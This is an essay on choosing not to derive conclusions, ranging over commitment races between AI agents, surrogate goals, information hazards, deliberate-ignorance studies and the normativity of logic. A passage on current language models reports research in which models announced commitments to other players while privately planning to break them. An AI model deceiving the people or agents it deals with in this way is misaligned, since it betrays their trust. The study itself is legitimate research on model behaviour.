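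Notes written within days of the post express less confidence in its main argument. A note from 13 April 2025 puts the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other party accurately while still deciding what to commit to. A note from 16 April reports a possibly fatal flaw. An agent may gain by adding an exception to her commitment, under which she yields to anyone who bound himself without knowing that she would make the exception. The exception saves her from pointless fights and cannot have encouraged those opponents to bind themselves. But if many agents add it, those who commit blindly do better than those who wait. The post now claims only that its rule could keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

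### Making failure less costly

Another approach accepts that agents may make incompatible commitments and tries to reduce the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AI systems, has proposed a programme of research on this. DiGiovanni's agenda for the programme describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Neither can immediately verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has too.

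A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they began with. They make the same demands as before, without having to agree on a fair division, but arrange for conflicting demands to lead to something less destructive than a fight.

One way is to renegotiate. Each side's program follows its original strategy unless this leads to conflict and the other side has a similar program. In that case, both propose an alternative and adopt it if their proposals match. According to DiGiovanni, work published in 2024 describes conditions under which each party would choose to take part in an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off than giving in completely would. For example, if two AI systems would each get nothing from a fight and 40% from giving in to the other's demand, each would get at least 40% under this arrangement.

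Another way is to adopt a *surrogate goal*. Suppose an agent starts to care about preserving a worthless file of random digits, and is as willing to make concessions to protect it as to prevent real harm. An extortionist can then threaten the file with the same chance of success. If the agent doesn't give in and he carries out the threat, only the file is lost. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

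However, making conflict less harmful may encourage larger demands. Suppose an agent can demand 40% or 60%, and thinks her opponent is equally likely to demand either. If a fight leaves both with nothing, demanding 60% gives her 30% on average, so she prefers the safe 40%. If renegotiation guarantees her 40% when both demand 60%, demanding 60% gives her 50% on average. When her opponent demands 60%, her larger demand leaves him with only 40% instead of 60%, so he may refuse to renegotiate with her.

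DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which an agent's opponents would be willing to take part. One candidate is that the agent's demands not depend on whether her opponents take part. A stricter one is that her demands not depend on what she expected her opponents to do about taking part when she chose those demands. She might meet the stricter condition by adopting a surrogate goal before she makes any demands, because she would then have something to lose from threats against that goal. If the surrogate goal must come first, an agent who rushes into other commitments could lose the chance to use one.

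People could also remove the option by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. He thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but he is not certain enough to rely on it. A commenter asks why systems powerful enough to be dangerous would not work this out themselves. DiGiovanni replies that general progress in AI may not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and that an early mistake might be irreversible. In his experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, although they help with some tasks. His *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how he would test models for such mistakes.

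### How current language models handle commitments

Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken helps only if the other driver understands that it is a commitment. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models may not share an understanding of what counts as a commitment. Three leading models played six games over 10 rounds, some in groups of identical models and some in mixed groups. In each round, a model stated its intention privately, then announced an action to the other players, and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all 10.

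The private statements also showed whether a model had planned to break its word. In the conditions with the most deception, the model had stated the deviation in its private plan more than 90% of the time. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another. The models could announce commitments but not bind themselves to them, so the results don't show how they would behave in a race with real commitments. They do suggest that a model could make a sincere commitment and still crash because its opponent thought it was bluffing.

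*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) examines models whose interests partly conflict and that cannot communicate, so they can influence each other only through prediction. A commenter on the work thinks it shows that some models have superrational tendencies, meaning that they expect others in the same position to reason as they do, and choose accordingly. These tendencies seem to help recent models at least avoid defecting against identical copies of themselves. The commenter doubts that they would be enough for different models to cooperate, because a model that wrongly expects its counterpart to reason the same way can cooperate and be exploited. The commenter sees some evidence that GPT-5, the main example in Chan's work, is vulnerable to this. To protect itself, such a model would have to predict how the other model actually reasons, and in a commitment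 race it could lose the chance to commit first by making that prediction.

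## Avoiding a harmful conclusion before reaching it

A driver in a commitment race who refuses to predict her opponent has judged the prediction dangerous without making it. This can seem impossible, because if an agent must know a conclusion to tell that it is harmful, she will recognize the harm too late to avoid the conclusion.

### Judging a derivation by its possible answers

The agent only has to decide whether to carry out a derivation, and she can do that without knowing how it will turn out. She needs to know the question, which answers are possible, roughly how probable each one is, and what would happen if she came to know it. The expected gain from deriving is then

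Σ *P*(*r*) × U(knowing *r*) − U(not knowing),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *r*. The utility of knowing *r* includes everything that would follow from her knowing it, such as her own later choices, her feelings and other people's reactions. The value of computation left out the last two, because it assumed that an answer matters only by helping her choose an act.

Sometimes every answer would do harm. The small company bidding for the internet contract knew that if it read the report, its rival would bid low whichever technology the report favoured, so the company did not need to estimate any probabilities. The tempted consumer did need to estimate them, because she would give in only if the harm turned out to be the smaller figure.

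This method works badly for open questions. Suppose an engineer wonders how a saboteur could disable a city's water supply. She can't list the possible answers beforehand, because they are what she is looking for. She can only judge the risk by the topic and by how similar investigations have turned out. If most found repairable faults and a few found faults that nobody could repair, she has a crude estimate.

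Making the estimate can also bring about what she wants to avoid. For example, a driver in a commitment race may have to think about her rival to judge whether thinking about him is safe.

### Expecting harm without expecting bad news

Somebody might refuse to examine a question because she expects the examination to convince her of something unwelcome. This reason is unstable. If an agent's probabilities are coherent and she trusts herself to update correctly, her present probability for a hypothesis H equals the average of her possible later ones:

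*P*(H) = Σ *P*(*r*) × *P*(H given *r*).

Suppose a shopkeeper thinks there is a 20% chance that her business partner has been stealing. She has all the receipts but has never added them up. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the total will show a shortfall, which would raise her probability of theft to 60%. If there is no shortfall, her probability must fall to about 3%, because 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 3% is about 20%. So adding up the receipts will probably make her less suspicious, but there is a 30% chance that it will make her much more suspicious.

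If she were sure that adding up the receipts would leave her at 60%, she should already be at 60%, unless she doesn't trust the process, for example because she thinks she would misread the figures. In that case, her real reason for not doing the sum is that she distrusts her own reasoning.

She can still expect adding up the receipts to do harm. Suppose she and her partner will present a joint bid to a client tomorrow, and she is bad at hiding her feelings. If she finds a shortfall tonight, the client will notice the tension and go elsewhere, which would cost her $10,000. If she finds none, she will be more relaxed, which is worth $500. The expected value of adding up the receipts tonight is 0.3 × (−$10,000) + 0.7 × $500 = −$2,650. She should do it after the meeting, if waiting a day does no other damage.

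Good's theorem concerns an agent whose opinion matters only for choosing an act, so it does not rule this out. The expected utility of each act, plotted against her probability for H, is a straight line. She always picks the act whose line is highest at her probability, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. Spreading her probability around the same average therefore can't lower her expected utility. But when her opinion also affects her mood or other people's behaviour, the graph can bend downwards, and then the same spread makes her worse off on average.

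### Which harms a derived conclusion can do

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) catalogued ways that true information can do harm. He defines an *information hazard* as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He does not estimate how common or serious these harms are. Much of the catalogue concerns messages between people, but several of his terms also fit conclusions that someone draws from what she already knows.

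| Bostrom's term | What suffers | Example of a derived conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment hazard | The thinker's happiness | A doctor works out from her own symptoms that she has an incurable disease |
| Spoiler hazard | The thinker's enjoyment | A reader identifies the murderer from the clues in chapter three |
| Commitment hazard | The thinker's aims | A negotiator works out that carrying out her threat would ruin her |
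| Knowing-too-much hazard | The thinker's safety | A clerk works out from the accounts that his employer is laundering money |
| Unveiling hazard | Everyone in an arrangement | Two partners reason backwards from the last day of their contract |
| Idea hazard | Other people | A biologist sees that two published methods could together produce a dangerous virus |

A person may be better off knowing a conclusion even if it is sure to cause her distress. Bostrom describes a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a war. If the letter with the news reaches her in time, she will spend her last days in despair. But according to some theories of well-being, being ignorant of what mattered most to her makes a person's life worse, so the mother may be better off reading the letter. Bostrom also allows for the view that some knowledge makes a life worse even when it causes no distress.

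Commitment hazards include blackmail, which can't work until the victim learns that the blackmailer has compromising information about her. In the game of Chicken, a driver could wear a blindfold so that she doesn't know how close the other car is and can't reliably swerve at the last moment.

A knowing-too-much hazard depends on what other people think someone knows. When Stalin's wife died in 1932, apparently by suicide, the authorities gave the cause as appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and the regime later executed them after a trial supposedly about something else. The clerk in the table would not be much safer if he had the accounts on his desk but had never put them together, because his employer could not tell whether he had and might not want to take the chance.

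In one example of Bostrom's unveiling hazard, reasoning alone causes the harm. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose there are 10 rounds, and each player gets 3 points in a round of mutual cooperation and 1 in a round of mutual defection. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Players who reason this way get 10 points each. Bostrom attributes the loss to learning how many rounds there are, but two players who knew the number and never worked backwards from it could still cooperate and get up to 30 each.

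A dangerous idea usually has to be shared before anyone can misuse it. Bostrom thinks this happens easily, since someone who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also make them more dangerous. Still, a biologist who can keep quiet may have good reason to finish the derivation, because she might find a defence.

A conclusion can also do harm because one of the premises is false. In Bostrom's example, Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and that he must do whatever it says. He does not know that it tells him to drink sea water. If he had memorized the text but never applied that line to himself, he would be safer not thinking about it. But if he did think about it, he might notice that the conclusion is absurd and begin to doubt the scripture. Bostrom observes that more information may be the best remedy when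 the danger comes from having only part of it.

### People who choose not to know

Psychologists call this kind of choice *deliberate ignorance*. In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel classified it by purpose. People may stay ignorant to control their emotions, to preserve suspense, to perform better, to gain a strategic advantage, to judge fairly, or to avoid more information than they can manage.

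Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), measured how common the first two motives are. They restrict the term to questions that matter to the person and that she could have answered for free, which excludes Savage's bettor and anyone who is not interested. In representative surveys in Germany and Spain, they asked people whether they would want to know about ten future events. Between 85% and 90% would not want to know about negative events, and between 40% and 70% would not want to know about positive ones. Only 1% consistently wanted to know. Scientific American reports that the surveys included more than 2,000 people, 87% of whom did not want to know the date of their own death and 90% of whom did not want to know when their partner would die.

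These questions were hypothetical, and people may refuse an answer less often when it is really available and they can use it. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite medical studies in which about 10% of Canadian adults with a family history of Huntington's disease declined a predictive test. In Malawi, 20% of adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their test results, even when researchers offered to pay them to find out.

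They explain this by proposing that people try to avoid the greatest regret they might feel. Suppose a man is deciding whether to find out when he will die. Compared with remaining ignorant, learning that he will die young would be worth −7 to him, because the dread would outweigh the chance to plan. Learning that he will live to an average age would be worth 1, and learning that he will live long would be worth 4. He doesn't ask, because he might regret asking by 7 but would regret not asking by at most 4.

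This rule needs only a list of the possible answers, so a person can apply it before knowing anything about which is true. But it leaves out their probabilities. If the man has a 10% chance of dying young, a 60% chance of an average life and a 30% chance of a long one, finding out is worth 0.1 × (−7) + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.1 on average, so by his own valuation he would do better to ask. In the surveys, people who preferred not to know were also more averse to risk and bought life and legal insurance more often. This fits the theory, though general caution could explain it too.

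People also avoid information that would make selfishness uncomfortable. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a dictator game, in which one participant chooses between two ways of paying herself and a second participant. In one version, as *First Show Me the Money* describes it, the dictator sees what each option pays her and can then reveal, for free, what it pays the other person. For example, she might see that one option pays her $6 and the other $5, but not whether the $6 option leaves the other person with very little or is better for both of them. If she doesn't look, she can take the $6 without knowing whether she has hurt anyone.

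Many participants didn't look, and they behaved less fairly than dictators who could see both payments from the start. Larson and Capra (2009), in their comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design that also controlled for other explanations. Even without knowing the other person's payment, the dictators could realize that learning it might put them under pressure to give up a dollar.

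### Refusing a message and refusing an inference

In both the surveys and the dictator game, someone else held the answer, and participants only had to decline it. It is harder to avoid combining two facts one already knows. Suppose a man whose mother had Huntington's disease has decided not to take the genetic test. His adult daughter then tells him that she has tested positive, and there is no history of the disease on her mother's side. A person with the gene has almost always inherited it from a parent, so even if he still refuses the test, he would find it hard not to conclude that he carries the gene.

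A person can refuse to draw an inference only if there is time between seeing the question and seeing the answer. The shopkeeper can choose not to add up her receipts because doing so would take all evening. The man's inference takes a single step, so he may complete it before he can decide whether he wants to. Even with more time, the shopkeeper has to keep deciding not to add up her receipts, because she will still have them tomorrow.

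These studies do not show how well people can refuse to draw an inference. To test this, researchers could give one group two facts that together imply something unwelcome, and another group two facts that imply something neutral by an equally easy step. If the first group failed more often to answer questions that required combining the facts, that would show they had drawn the conclusion less often. The researchers would still have to find out whether they had avoided it deliberately.

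Some people may instead weaken the evidence in advance. Bostrom mentions the theory that students put off preparing for an exam to protect their self-esteem. A student who fails after studying hard has to conclude that she lacks ability, but that conclusion doesn't follow if she studied for only one night. Procrastinating keeps her from ever having the premises for it, though it also makes failure more likely.

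### Where the means of avoidance break down

An agent who wants to avoid a conclusion can begin the derivation and stop before reaching it. But if she stops because the conclusion is starting to look bad, she has already learned something. Suppose the shopkeeper begins adding up the receipts and plans to stop at the first sign of a shortfall. If she stops, she already considers theft more likely than she did before. To learn nothing from stopping, she has to choose the stopping point without regard to what she finds, e.g., by stopping after the January receipts. But those receipts may be enough to settle the question.

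Avoiding the whole topic is safer, but she may lose more than she gains. If a topic contains 99 useful conclusions worth 1 each and one harmful conclusion that would set her back 50, avoiding all of them leaves her worse off by 49. Avoidance is better only if the harm is greater than 99. She also has to decide where the topic ends, and she may still be led to the conclusion from outside it. For example, when Bostrom's father missed an important football match, he used to avoid every news source so that he could enjoy the repeat. But Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match, could never resist hinting at the result, and Bostrom's father would guess who had won.

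Another option is to have someone else do the work and report only what is safe to know. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of being healthy, a 20% chance of having a treatable disease and a 10% chance of having an untreatable one. She asks a friend to read her test results and speak only if the disease is treatable. If he says nothing, her probability of an untreatable disease rises from 10% to 12.5% (10 of the remaining 80 percentage points). That small increase is worth accepting to learn about anything she can treat. But if the friend also told her when she was healthy, his silence would reveal that she had the untreatable disease, so the arrangement works only if he stays silent about many harmless results too.

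Deleting an answer has similar limits. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced on condition that nobody published his result for a gene that indicates the risk of Alzheimer's disease, or revealed it to him. But people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so the rest of a genome can contain clues to the missing part. The friend or laboratory that deletes the answer also has to know it, so others can learn it from them, and they take on any danger that comes from knowing too much.

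Forgetting a conclusion can't undo distress it has already caused, but it could prevent harms that depend on later choices. People can't forget on demand, and trying to suppress a thought sometimes makes it more prominent. A computer program could delete the result, but if it keeps the premises, it may derive the same result again. It could leave itself a note not to repeat the derivation, but a note written only when the answer is bad would reveal the answer. To avoid this, the program would have to commit, before starting the derivation, to writing the same note whatever the result.

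### Acting as though one did not know

An agent who already knows the answer might still act as she would have without it, but to do so she needs to know how she would have acted. In *Pretending not to know reveals a capacity for model-based self-simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips tested this ability in 1,001 adults. In one experiment, 500 played Battleship, clicking on the squares of a grid to find hidden ships. In the other, 501 played Hangman, guessing the letters of a hidden word. Each participant played five normal games and five with the solution on the screen throughout. In the games with the solution shown, they earned a bonus for playing as they would have without it.

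The pretenders imitated normal play well in many respects. Battleship players clicked about 16 times per game whether or not they were pretending. Hangman pretenders made 2.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.9 in normal games, but they made more of them for words that were harder to guess in normal play. They also reproduced timing details, such as slowing down after a successful guess. When other participants watched replays and tried to tell who was pretending, they were right 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

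Pretenders did not imitate normal play perfectly. In Battleship, a player who has hit two adjacent squares may not know whether she has found a short ship or part of a longer one. If the long ship was still hidden, normal players checked the next square 52% of the time, compared with 22% for pretenders. Pretenders' games were also too similar to one another, with fewer very lucky or unlucky ones. A simple statistical classifier using only three features of each game identified pretenders with 72% accuracy in Battleship and 60% in Hangman, compared with 50% for guessing. So someone who fools human observers may not fool a predictor that analyses her behaviour.

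The most revealing failure came when participants took over a half-finished game of Hangman. The word was a six-letter fruit with A as its second, fourth and sixth letters. Among people who didn't know the answer, 90% guessed B or N, presumably because they thought of BANANA. So did 78% of pretenders who knew the word was BANANA, but only 29% of those who knew it was PAPAYA. Many of this last group avoided P, so they realized PAPAYA would be hard to guess, but not that BANANA would come to mind at once.

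Mazor and colleagues conclude that people imitate their own ignorance by using a simplified model of how they think. They can't rule out that some participants managed to ignore the solution, but few reported trying to, and the solution was hard to ignore. If they are right, pretending works best when the agent has a rule for what an ignorant person would do, and works badly when she would have had to think of something that her knowledge now obscures. Pretending is easy for an agent who decided long ago to pay the counterfactual mugger, since she only has to remember the decision. It is much harder for a negotiator who wants to make the offer she would have made before learning her opponent's limit.

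The participants also had a financial incentive to imitate ignorance faithfully. By contrast, an agent who could profit from using what she knows would be tempted to conclude that she would have acted the same way without that knowledge.

### What a refusal to look reveals

Other people can learn something from an agent's refusal to find something out. In the auction for the internet contract, the rival could tell from the small company's refusal that the company had not read the report, but could learn nothing about the contents from it, because the company did not know them.

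A refusal is more revealing if the agent already has some hint of the answer. Suppose a buyer offers to pay for a survey of a house's foundations. Half of owners have noticed cracks, and every owner who has noticed them refuses. One in five of the others also refuses, to avoid the inconvenience. When an owner refuses, the probability that she has seen cracks is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. She has avoided learning how bad the damage is, but the buyer now thinks she has probably seen cracks and will offer less. If owners who had noticed no cracks also always refused, the probability would stay at 50%.

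So a visible refusal still helps an agent who wants others to believe that she doesn't know something. It fails if she wants to keep them uncertain about the fact itself and they can infer that she would have looked if she had expected good news. A dictator who leaves the other person's payment hidden has the same problem. Someone determined to be fair would look, since it costs nothing, so anyone who sees the dictator decline has reason to think she wanted the larger payment whatever it did to the other person.

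Hiding a topic can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone concealing an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. He cites Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk had a similar effect. A laboratory that suddenly abandons a line of research may alert its rivals to it.

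An agent who refuses in private avoids giving these signals, and private refusal is easier with thoughts than with surveys or reports. But a secret refusal can't influence anyone who needs to know about it, such as the human in the number game.

An agent who has to refuse in public can reveal less by following a general rule. American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury. If they withheld only damaging records and announced clean ones, jurors could infer from silence that the defendant had a record. Because the rule applies to everyone, jurors can't infer anything from silence, but defendants with clean records can't benefit from them.

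## Whether logic obliges a thinker to draw conclusions

People who decline to work something out usually have practical reasons. The answer may take too much effort to find, or knowing it may hurt them. A critic could accept these reasons and still object that someone who has the premises and doesn't draw the conclusion is thinking badly.

Jaakko Hintikka's early answer was that someone who says she does not know something that follows from what she knows is not irrational or open to criticism, but her position is indefensible. Suppose a woman says that she knows the rules of arithmetic but not whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. If a friend takes her through the calculation, she has to withdraw the second statement, so her position was indefensible from the start.

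Hintikka's test concerns what a thinker could maintain after seeing a consequence of her information, so it doesn't settle whether she should look for that consequence. It also doesn't distinguish a thinker who has merely missed the consequence from one who avoids it on purpose. Suppose a father knows that whoever borrowed the car on Friday night dented it, and that only his son borrowed it that night. To avoid concluding that his son dented the car, he thinks about something else. His position is indefensible in the same way as that of someone who merely missed the consequence, but most people would think worse of his reasoning.

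### What follows and what to believe

Gottlob Frege wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one ought to think if one is to think at all. Gilbert Harman questioned this, most fully in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that logic is about which statements follow from which, while a theory of reasoning is about how people should form and revise their beliefs, and that it is not clear that any interesting rule leads from one to the other. Steinberger's *Three ways in which logic might be normative* (2019) sets out four objections, most of them Harman's, to the simplest such rule, that one should believe whatever follows from one's beliefs.

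Following the rule can lead a thinker to make the wrong change to her beliefs. A woman believes that the library opens every Monday and that today is Monday, which together imply that the library is open today, but she is standing at its locked door. She should give up one of her two beliefs, and logic cannot determine which.

The rule also demands too much, because anyone who accepts the axioms of Peano Arithmetic would have to believe all their theorems, including any whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons.

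Harman's best-known objection is that drawing every implied conclusion would clutter the mind. A person can infer "I am wearing blue socks or Elvis Presley was an alien" from "I am wearing blue socks", along with endlessly many similar disjunctions. She would be irrational to spend her limited time and memory on such conclusions merely because they follow.

The last objection is the preface paradox. A historian writes a book containing 300 claims and is 99% sure of each. If her errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is only about 5%. She believes each claim and reasonably disbelieves their conjunction, even though it follows from them by a very easy inference.

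The need to avoid clutter is an excuse for the woman who has not computed the digit, if she has no use for it, but not for the father, because his conclusion matters to him and would take up hardly any room. MacFarlane (2017), in *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?*, reports Hartry Field's reply that clutter is not a counterexample at all. Field says that people who ignore trivial consequences still accept a norm for belief against doing so, but let a different norm, about the use of resources, override it.

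Field and Harman disagree about Savage's bettor, who guesses a digit because computing it would cost more than the prize. Field thinks she falls short as a thinker but has a good excuse, while Harman thinks she has done nothing that needs an excuse. One way to choose between the two views is to imagine that thinking took no effort and memory was unlimited. If Field is right, a person who believed she was wearing blue socks would then be at fault for not concluding that either she was wearing blue socks or Elvis was an alien. That is hard to believe, because she would still have no interest in the conclusion.

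### Three principles tested on two people

A *bridge principle* is a rule about how logical implication bears on what to believe. MacFarlane classified the candidates in an unpublished 2004 paper. They differ, for example, in whether they concern full belief or degrees of belief, and in whether they give a person an obligation or only a reason. Three of them, listed from strongest to weakest, apply whenever premises A₁, …, Aₙ together imply a conclusion C.

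- *Closure*: if a person believes A₁, …, Aₙ, she ought to believe C.
- *No gap*: she ought not to believe A₁, …, Aₙ fully without also believing C fully.
- *No conflict*: she ought not to believe A₁, …, Aₙ while disbelieving C, i.e., while believing that C is false.

Harman aimed his objections at Closure. No gap is Field's principle, and he treats it as part of what people mean when they call an argument valid. No gap has an advantage in the locked library example, since the woman can satisfy it by giving up a premise.

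Suppose the trillionth digit of pi is in fact even.

| Principle | Woman who has not computed the digit | Father who avoids the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Violates it until she believes the digit is even | Violates it until he believes his son dented the car |
| No gap | Violates it unless she stops fully believing the axioms | Violates it unless he stops fully believing a premise |
| No conflict | Complies if she has no opinion | Complies if he has no opinion |

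Both people violate Closure and No gap, but neither violates No conflict. No gap would also let the woman comply by starting to doubt arithmetic, which is ridiculous. No conflict seems right about her as long as she suspends judgement, but it is too lenient on him. Even if someone reminded him of both premises and asked him directly whether his son dented the car, he could say he had no view and still comply. MacFarlane calls this logical obtuseness and treats it as an objection to principles that only forbid disbelief.

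Using degrees of belief helps with the historian's case but not the woman's. Field proposes that a person's uncertainty about the conclusion of a valid argument should be no greater than the sum of their uncertainties about the premises. Someone who is 99% sure of each of ten premises should be at least 90% sure of what follows from them. With 300 such premises, the permitted uncertainty exceeds 100%, so the historian is free to disbelieve the conjunction. But under this rule a woman who is certain of the axioms has to be certain of the digit, so her sensible probability of one half violates it.

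Another option is to weaken the obligation, so that a person has only *a reason* to believe what follows. The woman's reason to believe the conclusion is then weaker than her reason to save effort. But the father could say the same about his wish for a quiet weekend. Steinberger reports a test of MacFarlane's that counts against such principles. When a conclusion is easy to see and worth considering, there is something wrong with a person who firmly accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion because of other reasons.

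One could also limit the obligation to consequences that a person recognizes. This would excuse the woman, but also the father, provided he stops thinking before he recognizes what follows. MacFarlane objects to such limits because people seek logical knowledge to find out how they already ought to revise their beliefs. If the obligation began only with recognition, people who understood less would have fewer obligations.

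On MacFarlane's reading of Frege, the obligation to follow logic comes from a more basic rule against judging what isn't true. Shoaibi observes in *Veritism and the Normativity of Logic* that the most prominent explanations of such an obligation appeal in some way to the idea that belief aims at truth. A rule against false belief counts against violations of No conflict, because a person who believes the premises and disbelieves the conclusion must be wrong about something. The historian must also be wrong about something, and knows it, but can't tell where. The woman who has no opinion about the digit, however, believes nothing false, so the rule gives her no reason to compute it.

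A thinker is obliged to derive conclusions only if she should acquire truths as well as avoid errors. There are endless trivial truths, so this requirement has to be limited to truths worth having. Whether she should compute a digit, for example, then depends on how much knowing it matters to her.

*Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms* uses a formal model to determine which bridge principles follow from norms for belief that people have independent reason to accept. In *A new bridge principle for the normativity of logic*, Orilia (2022) argues that Steinberger's list of tests needs revision and proposes another principle.

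### An ideal that nobody can meet

Steinberger thinks the two sides have often talked past each other because they want different things from a bridge principle. It can serve as a *directive*, which guides a person while she reasons, an *evaluation*, which compares the result with a standard, or an *appraisal*, which is a basis for praising or blaming her. In his example, someone lends her bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and the friend dies in an accident soon after setting off. If acts are judged only by their actual results, lending the bicycle was wrong. But the lender couldn't foresee the accident, so she is not to blame and could not have used that standard to decide.

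Closure and No gap look much better as evaluations. The woman's opinions leave out something that her information settles, and we can say so without blaming her or advising her to compute it. We usually judge people by what we could reasonably expect them to see. A logic teacher may fault a student for missing a proof that needs only the rules from earlier lessons, but not for missing one that needs rules the class hasn't covered yet.

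This standard allows criticism of the father but not of the woman. His circumstances also matter. If he was driving on ice when the thought began to form and put it off until he got home, nobody should blame him for waiting.

Philosophers who defend omniscience as an ideal also treat it as a standard of evaluation. David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), argues that ideally rational degrees of belief would obey the laws of probability, and that it is no objection that humans cannot achieve this. Declan Smithies, in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), holds that the facts of logic justify certainty about logical truths, whether or not anyone has done the reasoning. Elga and Rayo, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), cite Smithies for the distinction between ideal standards of rationality, which require omniscience, and ordinary ones, which do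 not.

The usual complaint, that an ideal nobody can meet gives no guidance, is correct within limits. The ideal probability for "even" is 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd. The woman, who assigns one half, can't tell whether to raise or lower her probability, and a guess is as likely to take her further from the ideal as closer to it. Even after she has done the calculation, she should not be as certain as the ideal thinker, because she may have made a mistake.

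Defenders of logical omniscience as an ideal can reply that it was never meant to guide a thinker. It can measure how far she falls short without implying that she could have done better. In chess, perfect play determines which of two moves was the mistake, even though nobody plays perfectly and nobody blames a beginner for missing a win forty moves deep.

Measuring distance from the ideal is harder in logic than this reply suggests. Everyone fails to believe infinitely many consequences of what they believe, so we can't rank thinkers by counting the gaps. Steinberger cites Lyle Zynda's work on comparing degrees of coherence, which may show how imperfect thinkers can be nearer to the ideal or further from it. But any such measure must weight some gaps more than others. Someone who computes another million digits of pi has filled a million gaps, yet few people would say she has become much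 more rational. If the weights depend on what she needs to know, the ideal includes the practical considerations it was supposed to leave out.

### Questions one has chosen not to pursue

Even if the woman's opinions fall short of an ideal, she may have been right not to work on them. Several epistemologists now ask how the norms for pursuing a question relate to the norms for believing an answer. Jane Friedman, in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), argues that the two conflict ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry). In her example, someone sits outside the Chrysler Building counting its windows. She also has excellent evidence about the people and traffic around her. Familiar norms of belief permit her to draw conclusions from any of it, but if she keeps doing so she will lose count, so as an inquirer she should ignore it. Friedman takes such conflicts as a reason to rethink the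 familiar norms.

The severity of the conflict depends on how much the norms for belief demand. Under Closure, almost any sustained inquiry would involve breaking them, because the person counting windows would always be neglecting other conclusions. If the norms merely permit her to draw those conclusions, she can still have good reason to leave them undrawn, much as someone may be entitled to spend her rent money on shoes but have good reason not to. Under No conflict, she breaks no norm by having no opinion about the traffic.

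In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), David Thorstad studies inquirers with limited time and ability. He judges inquiry by its consequences, and he separates whether someone inquired rationally from whether her resulting beliefs are rational. If he is right to separate them, a person can be justified in leaving a question alone and still go wrong in what she believes about it in the meantime.

The shopkeeper who puts off adding up her receipts, for example, thinks there is a 20% chance that her partner is stealing. She may have an excellent reason to wait, but she should stay at 20% until she has other evidence. She would be making a mistake if, after a month of not looking, she felt sure of his honesty because nothing had come to light, since nothing was likely to while the receipts stayed in the drawer. Similarly, the father may put off thinking about Friday night until after dinner, but he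 should not spend dinner believing that his son has never damaged a car.

The separation helps the father less. Unlike the shopkeeper, he has nothing left to investigate once he has both premises in mind, and he probably cannot postpone the question as he could a project.

### Obvious and remote consequences

Elga and Rayo show that if a person has a single set of probabilities, we cannot require her to believe the obvious consequences of her beliefs and excuse her from believing the remote ones. Suppose her confidence never falls when she passes from a statement to an obvious consequence of it. If she is 99% sure of the first statement in a long chain, and each statement follows obviously from the one before, she must be at least 99% sure of every statement in the chain, including the last, however remote it is from the first.

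Dropping all such requirements is no better, because a person who understands the word "and" shouldn't be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo want a decision theory that avoids both extremes. Their opening example is John Watson, who has seconds to answer a logic problem before Moriarty's bomb goes off and has a note with the answer within easy reach. On the standard theory, Watson is already certain of the answer, so even the slight effort of looking is wasted, yet looking is obviously permissible.

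Their solution gives a person several sets of probabilities, each for different conditions. In their example, someone is trying to complete a six-letter crossword entry ending in MT. He knows the word "dreamt" and would spell it correctly in an essay, but he can't use that knowledge when he is looking at the blanks. An *access table* lists the conditions he may be in and the probabilities he acts on in each. Each set of probabilities is coherent in itself. A logically competent person has to respect the simple logical connections among the sentences she is attending to, but she may miss other connections.

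Thinking then consists of attending to one thing after another and keeping what one learns. Moriarty has an associate offer Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence is true. The sentence is equivalent to saying that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both, but this is hard to see because the sentence is so long. Watson works through it piece by piece, finds the contradiction and declines the bet.

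Elga and Rayo judge his decision to think by its expected utility, much as Russell and Wefald judged computations. If he at first gave the sentence a 20% chance of being true, he would expect to gain £4 more by working it out before deciding than by accepting at once. He should therefore think it over if the effort would bother him less than losing £4.

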